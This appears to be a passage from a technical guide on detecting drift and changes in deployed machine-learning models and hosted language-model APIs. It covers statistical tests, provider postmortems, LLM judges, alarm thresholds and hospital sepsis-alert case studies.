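The early study *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 98% to 2%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

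Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. A model that nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June would get these scores even if it couldn't distinguish primes from composites in either month. GPT-4 also seemed worse at writing code, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its programs and the test counted programs with these marks as failures to run.

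The objection is right about capability, but a customer whose software feeds the model's output straight into another program still has a broken system. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar failures in a small manual test of Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Engineers should therefore score format and content separately, since a format change may need only a small fix to the receiving program. The paper also suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change explains why a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next day. With only one run a day, random variation could explain it equally well.

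OpenAI had openly released the two versions of GPT-4 as different models, so the study was not evidence of undisclosed changes either. Kirgis and others came closer to such evidence in 2026, when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a single model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

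### Comparing the text itself

An exam needs correct answers and uses only part of each response. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead test whether two sets of responses could have come from the same model:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten responses to each from a reference, either an earlier period of the same service or a copy of the model that the engineer runs.
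3. Collect the same number from the service now.
4. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
5. Use these counts as the similarity measure in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and find the p-value by shuffling the responses between the two sets or by drawing more samples from the reference.

"The pump runs hot" and "The pump runs cold" have the same word in three of four positions. Comparing responses by position is crude, because one extra word at the start of a response shifts everything after it. But it needs far fewer samples than checking for identical responses, since long responses are rarely identical.

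With ten responses per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77% of the time across conditions. It was much less likely to detect a change when the provider had only halved the model's numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They compared each service with the published weights at both precisions, and 11 differed significantly from both. One service differed from the published model about as much as a different company's model would have. Percy Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

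A statistically significant difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, run a similar comparison on a schedule. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the responses to embeddings, and signals a change when the accumulated evidence of a difference from a baseline crosses a threshold. In trials with hourly checks on a model they ran themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compression at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They report no false-alarm rate. Every check uses the same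 baseline, so an unrepresentative one would make all later checks look slightly different and could cause a false alarm.

### Tracking token probabilities

The list of probabilities from which a model draws a token contains much more information than the token itself. Some services return the top of this list, usually as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use it like this:

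1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat at least ten times in each period, because the values fluctuate slightly.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period.
4. Take the average absolute difference between the two periods, and judge it by shuffling the responses between them.

In symbols, with āᵢ for the average log probability of token i and k tokens in all,

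S = (1/k) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

If three tokens' averages move by 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03, S is 0.05. A prompt of one arbitrary letter is enough because retraining or compression usually alters all the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for any prompt.

To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five small models by retraining them a little, adding noise or deleting weights. The score in the table is the AUC, here the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger difference than a comparison with an unaltered one:

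| Method | Access needed | Yearly cost | AUC | Smallest share of weights deleted that it detected well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 | 1/16 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | 1/1,000 or less |

The low score for Model Equality Testing is compatible with the 77% that Gao and colleagues reported, because many of these alterations were much smaller than the ones they tested. The overall advantage of token probabilities over the fixed questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is not. The costs are for one response to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Since a comparison needs ten responses to each prompt, collecting a full set of new data takes ten hours.

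The main drawback is that many services do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the services that responded did so. A provider could also recognise a request as unusual as "x" and return a stored reply. Because the method uses only the first token, it would also miss a change that only made answers shorter.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. If a tie is exact, three responses to one prompt are identical a quarter of the time. This happens on all of five such prompts only about once in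 1,000 checks, so it is strong evidence that the model has changed.

With five prompts and three responses to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 on a similar benchmark, and a full check every hour cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. At temperature zero, the team found tied prompts on 78% of 131 services. The prompts rarely work on a different model, so an engineer has to search for new ones after the model is replaced.

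### Changes in live services

Both teams also monitored commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to flag 37 suspected changes across 189 services over more than four months, or about 0.9 per service per year. They flagged none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. With tied prompts, they flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days, or about 2.4 per service per year. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the services and the rules for flagging a change differed.

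Few of these changes have been independently confirmed. One of the eight, the Together AI switch described above, directly matched a public announcement. When the team asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Leshin and colleagues had one clear success, when the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. They also raised an alarm at nearly every check on another provider's copy of the same model, which suggests constant variation rather than a series of separate changes.

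The token-probability study compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged only changes that stood out very clearly. This strict threshold keeps false alarms down, but a moving baseline would miss slow drift unless the engineer also keeps a fixed one.

A method that detects a single step of retraining will also detect many harmless changes, so it works best as a lightweight check that triggers the fixed exam. The exam should still run occasionally without an alarm, to catch changes that don't appear in the first token.

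### Three faults at Anthropic

Providers have far better access than their customers, but they can also miss a decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in its Claude models:

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; the fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 when short requests went to servers set up for very long texts |
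| Wrong server settings | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; removed from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

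Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults because the results were noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the symptoms varied between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

The sample-size formula shows how hard the first fault was to detect at the start. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and gets every misrouted request wrong. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, accuracy falls to 79.4%, and detecting that drop takes about 62,000 prompts in each of two independent runs. With 16% misrouted, about 180 prompts per run would be enough, but only if the exam runs on the live service during the hours when misrouting is that high. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

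A program can detect the second fault without measuring accuracy by searching for Thai characters, which almost never belong in an answer to an English question. If one answer in 500 contains them, a sample of 1,500 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. Anthropic has added a check of this kind to its deployment process.

### Drift in agents

Claude Code is an *agent*, a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. An agent can get worse while the model underneath stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in the surrounding software:

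- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

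None of these changes affected customers who called the model directly, so a fixed exam sent directly to the model would have missed all three. An exam of single questions in Claude Code would have missed the second, because the bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. An agent's exam therefore has to run in the product people use and include long, interrupted tasks.

For the first change, Anthropic's tests had correctly shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, and the company accepted them in exchange for speed. Users were less willing to accept the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In the third case, weeks of testing showed no decline, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations.

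Long tasks also magnify small changes. If a task has 20 steps and fails when any step fails, a drop in each step's success rate from 99% to 98% lowers the task's success rate from 82% to 67%. Detecting that drop takes about 130 complete tasks in each run, or 2,600 steps, compared with about 2,300 steps when they are tested separately. Complete tasks are still the better test, because an agent may correct its own mistakes, and faults like the lost reasoning don't appear in isolated steps.

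### When the judge changes too

Exact answers are easy to mark by program, but summaries and conversations are not. Many engineers therefore use a second language model as a judge. If that model is also hosted, it can change as well, and the measured score then mixes the two changes:

measured score = (share truly right × share of right answers passed) + (share truly wrong × share of wrong answers passed)

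| | Truly right | Right answers the judge passes | Wrong answers the judge passes | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Only the judge changes, becoming stricter | 80% | 90% | 5% | 73% |
| The model gets worse and the judge more lenient | 75% | 97% | 21% | 78% |

In the second row, the engineer would look for a fault in a model that hasn't changed, and in the third they would see nothing wrong. The third case is more likely when one provider hosts both models, because a single update could affect both and related models tend to share errors.

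The pump factory has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its language model turns the mechanics' notes into the labels used to check the pump classifier. If a new version of the language model starts to label slight wear as a need for maintenance, the classifier's measured accuracy will change even though the pumps, the mechanics and the classifier have not.

The engineer can catch this by keeping a set of old answers that people have marked and having the judge mark them again before each exam. The stored answers can't change, so a shift in their marks beyond the usual variation must come from the judge. The set should contain plenty of wrong answers, because a judge that has become lenient will mainly change its marks on those. If the judge has changed, the engineer can have the new version mark the stored answers from both periods by the same standard. Running the judge on the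 factory's own computers, with fixed weights and software, removes most of the risk.

A set of old answers becomes less useful as the monitored model's style changes, because a judge may grade the old answers as it did before but misjudge new ones. The engineer therefore also needs people to grade a few randomly chosen new answers in each period. The correction that Zhang and colleagues apply to provisional labels then removes the judge's average error, including any new error.

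## Turning monitoring signals into alarms and responses

The pump factory could now have monitors on its pumps, classifiers, digital twins and language model, and their false alarms add up. Suppose an engineer extends the pump classifier to use 200 *features* (input variables, such as a pump's average temperature over the past hour) and tests each one for drift daily at the 1% level. Even if nothing changes, the tests will raise an average of two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

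Features that come from the same sensor tend to move together, so tests in practice are rarely independent. The average is still two false alarms a day, but they arrive in clusters. The engineer gets more quiet days, and occasionally a day with a dozen alarms that looks just like a real fault.

### Reducing false alarms

With the Bonferroni correction described earlier, the engineer would test each feature at the 0.01/200 = 0.00005 level, which keeps the daily chance of any false alarm to at most 1%. But a feature must then move by 4.1 standard errors instead of 2.6 to trigger an alarm. If a real fault moves one feature by 3 standard errors, the daily chance of catching it drops from 66% to 15%.

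A less drastic approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × q/200, where q is the chosen rate. Every feature up to the last one within its limit triggers an alarm. With q = 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Alarm |
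| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | No |

A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would raise only the first two alarms. But when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the procedure can still raise false alarms on up to one day in ten. For monitors that run indefinitely, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as SAFFRON, which spreads the allowance for false alarms over an unending sequence of tests.

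The engineer can also test only the ten features that most affect the classifier's predictions, which would produce one false alarm every ten days. But engineers usually use old data to measure a feature's influence, and a feature that matters little within its usual range can dominate the prediction if a software fault multiplies it by a thousand. Checks for missing or impossible values, which take little compute, should therefore still cover all 200 features.

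Separate thresholds for warnings and for action also help, because a warning is logged while a call for action interrupts someone's work. For example, the monitor could issue a warning at the 1% level and call for action only when the same feature triggers warnings on two days in a row. If the days are independent, false calls for action occur about once in 50 days across all 200 features. A fault that moves a feature by 3 standard errors triggers action after just under four days on average, compared with more than five days for a single-day test with the same false-alarm rate.

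### What averages hide

Average accuracy may fall only slightly, or not at all, when accuracy declines for one group of pumps. Suppose 80% of the pumps are an old make and 20% are a new one, and the classifier labels 95% of each correctly. If accuracy then rises to 97% on the old make and falls to 87% on the new one, the average is still 95%.

Monitoring each group separately takes many more labels. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% across the whole factory takes about 160 random inspections. Detecting the same fall in any one of ten makes would take about 300 inspections of each make, because each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. That is 3,000 inspections in all, which would take two and a half years at 100 a month. If the factory looks only for falls to 80% or worse, about 50 inspections of each make are enough.

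Operators may not know in advance which groups to watch. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the subgroup, above a minimum size, on which the model's performance has fallen the most. They also suggest testing whether the model's mistakes have shifted to different kinds of cases, which could reveal a problem even when average accuracy is steady.

This kind of search will always find a group that looks bad. Suppose the original classifier still classifies 88% of pumps correctly, and the engineer divides 2,000 inspected pumps into 100 groups of 20. By chance alone, accuracy in the worst group will typically be 65% or 70%. The engineer should therefore confirm any finding with new inspections of the same group.

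### Setting thresholds with simulated drift

A threshold should reflect how much harm people will accept, which is easier to judge from the number of cases affected than from statistical scores. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* uses such counts to describe how a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, worsened over time. The model was trained on patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. For every 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more sepsis case in 2017–2019 than in its original period and raised seven more false alarms.

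An engineer can also simulate drift before it happens and see how much the model can withstand. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, did this for a classifier that uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They built what they call a digital twin of the process that generates the data. It is a twin only in a loose sense, because they fitted it once to the survey and did not update it from a live system. The method has four steps:

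1. *Find the causal structure.* An algorithm tests which variables remain related after allowing for the others, and draws arrows from causes to effects. The team imposed some arrows' directions, for example by ruling out any cause of a person's age.
2. *Fit an equation to each variable.* The equation predicts the variable from its direct causes, with random noise added. Numbers get a linear regression and categories a logistic one.
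3. *Check the artificial data.* The equations should produce records with about the same distributions and correlations as the real survey, and the classifier should do about equally well on both.
4. *Weaken one link.* Replace its coefficient β with (1 + δ)β, generate new records, and test the classifier on them. Repeat with δ further below zero.

The team imagined that people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek treatment, perhaps because they prefer to help themselves. They weakened that link in 20 steps, down to half its original strength, and the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to about 0.69. Guessing would give a precision of about 0.50. The classifier fell below 0.70, the lowest precision the team had set as acceptable, when the link was about 35% weaker.

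In 50 repeated simulations, this *breaking point* averaged 33%, and 95% of the values lay between 21% and 44%. The repeats used the same fitted equations with new random numbers, so the range reflects only sampling noise, not any error in the equations. The team could have reduced this noise by generating more records at each step.

The simulation changed only how people's answers related to treatment, so the distributions of the 22 input features stayed the same. A monitor that compared each feature with the reference data still raised at least one alarm at 14 of the 21 stages, including the original settings. All were false alarms about the inputs, and they did not become more common as precision fell.

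The team then weakened the links for each of the five features with the most influence on the classifier. Only the link from work interference had a breaking point. Lafrance and colleagues conclude that influence alone doesn't show which features are risky. The other four features support this, since they were influential but had no breaking point. However, work interference had six times the influence of the next feature, so an engineer who ranked features by influence would have started with it.

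The result also depends on the assumed causes. The team repeated the simulation with three other causal structures, one of them deliberately implausible, and found breaking points between 30% and 40%. This is reassuring about the parts of the structure that varied, but every version assumed a direct link from work interference to treatment, linear equations and no unrecorded common causes. If the severity of a person's illness affects both their trouble at work and their decision to seek treatment, weakening the link between the two might not represent a change that could really happen.

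The team proposed using breaking points to set alarm thresholds but did not test this on a deployed system. For the pumps, the engineer could simulate the new seals by gradually raising the fault rate among pumps with normal readings. At the original rate of 5%, the classifier is right 88% of the time. If the factory tolerates a five-percentage-point drop in accuracy, the breaking point is a fault rate of 11.25%. Randomly inspecting about 120 pumps with normal readings would distinguish a fault rate of 11.25% from one of 5% four times in five.

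### Choosing a response

The same alarm can call for different responses depending on its cause. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) give the example of an online shop that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits by younger customers suddenly drop. If the shop is running a marketing campaign aimed at older people, the engineer can wait for it to end. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model may need retraining. If someone has changed the data format, the engineer should repair the pipeline. To find the cause, the engineer has to check the marketing calendar, news of competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

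The main responses differ in how quickly they work and what they can fix:

- *Investigate.* This is always necessary, but the model keeps making predictions in the meantime. If its mistakes are dangerous, the engineer may have to switch to something else first.
- *Fall back to a simpler controller.* The factory could return to maintenance by the calendar, or use the manufacturer's vibration limit. The fallback should not rely on a sensor that has failed.
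- *Roll back.* Restoring the previous model or software is quick if engineers have kept it. It helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the pumps have changed.
- *Retrain.* A new model can learn a real change in the pumps, but it needs labels from after the change, which may take months to collect.

A fallback can also apply to single cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of predicting their risk. Doctors then have to judge those patients without a prediction, but still get predictions for the rest.

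Someone also needs the authority to act. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls on hospitals to set up protocols for monitoring and updating their models. In its supplement, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend a committee that includes people who understand the model and people who know how the hospital will use it. Doctors and nurses should be able to report suspected problems directly to this committee. For each kind of change, the supplement lists what the committee and the staff should each look for.

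One of its examples shows why the cause matters. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, which recorded the same clinical measurements slightly differently. The researchers changed the form of the inputs, and the model then worked with both programs.

### The danger of retraining on faulty data

Retraining on faulty data builds the fault into the model. Suppose a classifier flags pumps above 80 °C, and a faulty thermometer starts to read three degrees high. The classifier now flags pumps whose true temperature is just above 77 °C, many of which are healthy. If an engineer retrains the classifier on these readings, it learns to flag pumps above a recorded 83 °C. Accuracy recovers and the alarm stops. But when a fitter replaces the thermometer, the classifier passes every pump between 80 and 83 °C, which is more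 dangerous than flagging healthy ones.

Automatic retraining makes such mistakes easier. Dolin and colleagues warn that a model that updates continually can adapt to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing, particularly for small groups of patients. Such a model also needs a steady supply of labels, and its failures are hard to trace because it keeps changing.

A safer procedure is to find the cause, repair or exclude any faulty data, and test the new model alongside the old one before switching to it. Chen and colleagues recommend this for digital twins. Finlayson and colleagues similarly suggest that a model new to a hospital first run silently, so that the hospital can check its predictions before doctors see them. The test data must also be sound, because the retrained pump classifier would pass a test that used readings from the faulty thermometer.

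### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day:

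| Week starting (days after first COVID-19 case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from the drop in patient numbers. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so fewer relatively healthy people were in their beds. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts nurses had to deal with also rose by 43% over the six weeks.

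Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker, but there was also reason to expect more false alerts. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. The hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off the model.

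The pause was reasonable even without proof that accuracy had fallen. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals' procedures for responding to them assume a bacterial infection. But the pause also meant that the model could no longer warn about patients who did have sepsis.

A simple monitor might have prompted an earlier review. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the third week after the first case, perhaps a week before Michigan's pause. These percentages are averages over 24 hospitals, so an alarm based on Michigan's own figures might have gone off earlier or later.

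But a comparison with 2019 would not have revealed that the model was already poor. DHInsights also describes a Michigan study of hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which a sepsis algorithm missed two-thirds of cases. Alongside the test for a decline, Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether current performance M₁ is below a fixed minimum, regardless of earlier performance. Michigan's model could have failed this second test without any drift.

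### Formal tests and knowledge of context

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with formal hypothesis tests. Clinicians often check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline. A formal test has a stated false-alarm rate, and an outside auditor can repeat it. Their proposed tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which they concede is a simplification.

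Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies, put more weight on context, meaning information about the system beyond the model's inputs, predictions and labels. They do so because tests on the inputs alone raise needless alarms and miss some failures. Many engineers already use context, for example in a rule that raises an alarm if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. But they often record such rules only in chat messages or private notes, where other teams can't find them.

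The two approaches complement each other, because a test can show that a change is larger than chance would explain, while context helps to show what caused it and whether it matters. I think the main risk in relying on context is that people can nearly always find a harmless explanation after an alarm. They can guard against this by writing down expected changes beforehand. If the factory's managers expect a rush of orders to raise the share of high readings from 20% to 40%, the engineer can record that forecast and test the new readings against 40%. A share of 55% would then still raise an alarm.

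### Current practice and legal duties

Much of this remains unsettled in practice. For the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with government staff, companies, researchers and other specialists, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by topic. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. It focuses on generative AI and lists difficulties that participants raised or that the papers described, but it does not measure how many organisations have each problem.

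Participants wanted guidance on how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger action. They also asked who is responsible for fixing a problem, and one said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Others thought an organisation without enough AI experts could become overconfident in its monitoring. Naveed and colleagues also found that research often overlooks practitioners' difficulties, and that there are few automated tools users can adapt to their own needs.

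Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a documented plan for monitoring them after sale, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The Act leaves the choice of statistical test and alarm threshold to the company.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. According to Dolin and colleagues, its guidelines emphasise continued evaluation in real use, with statistically valid performance monitoring. They add that the guidelines call for reproducible model versions, which is hard to reconcile with a model that changes after every new case.
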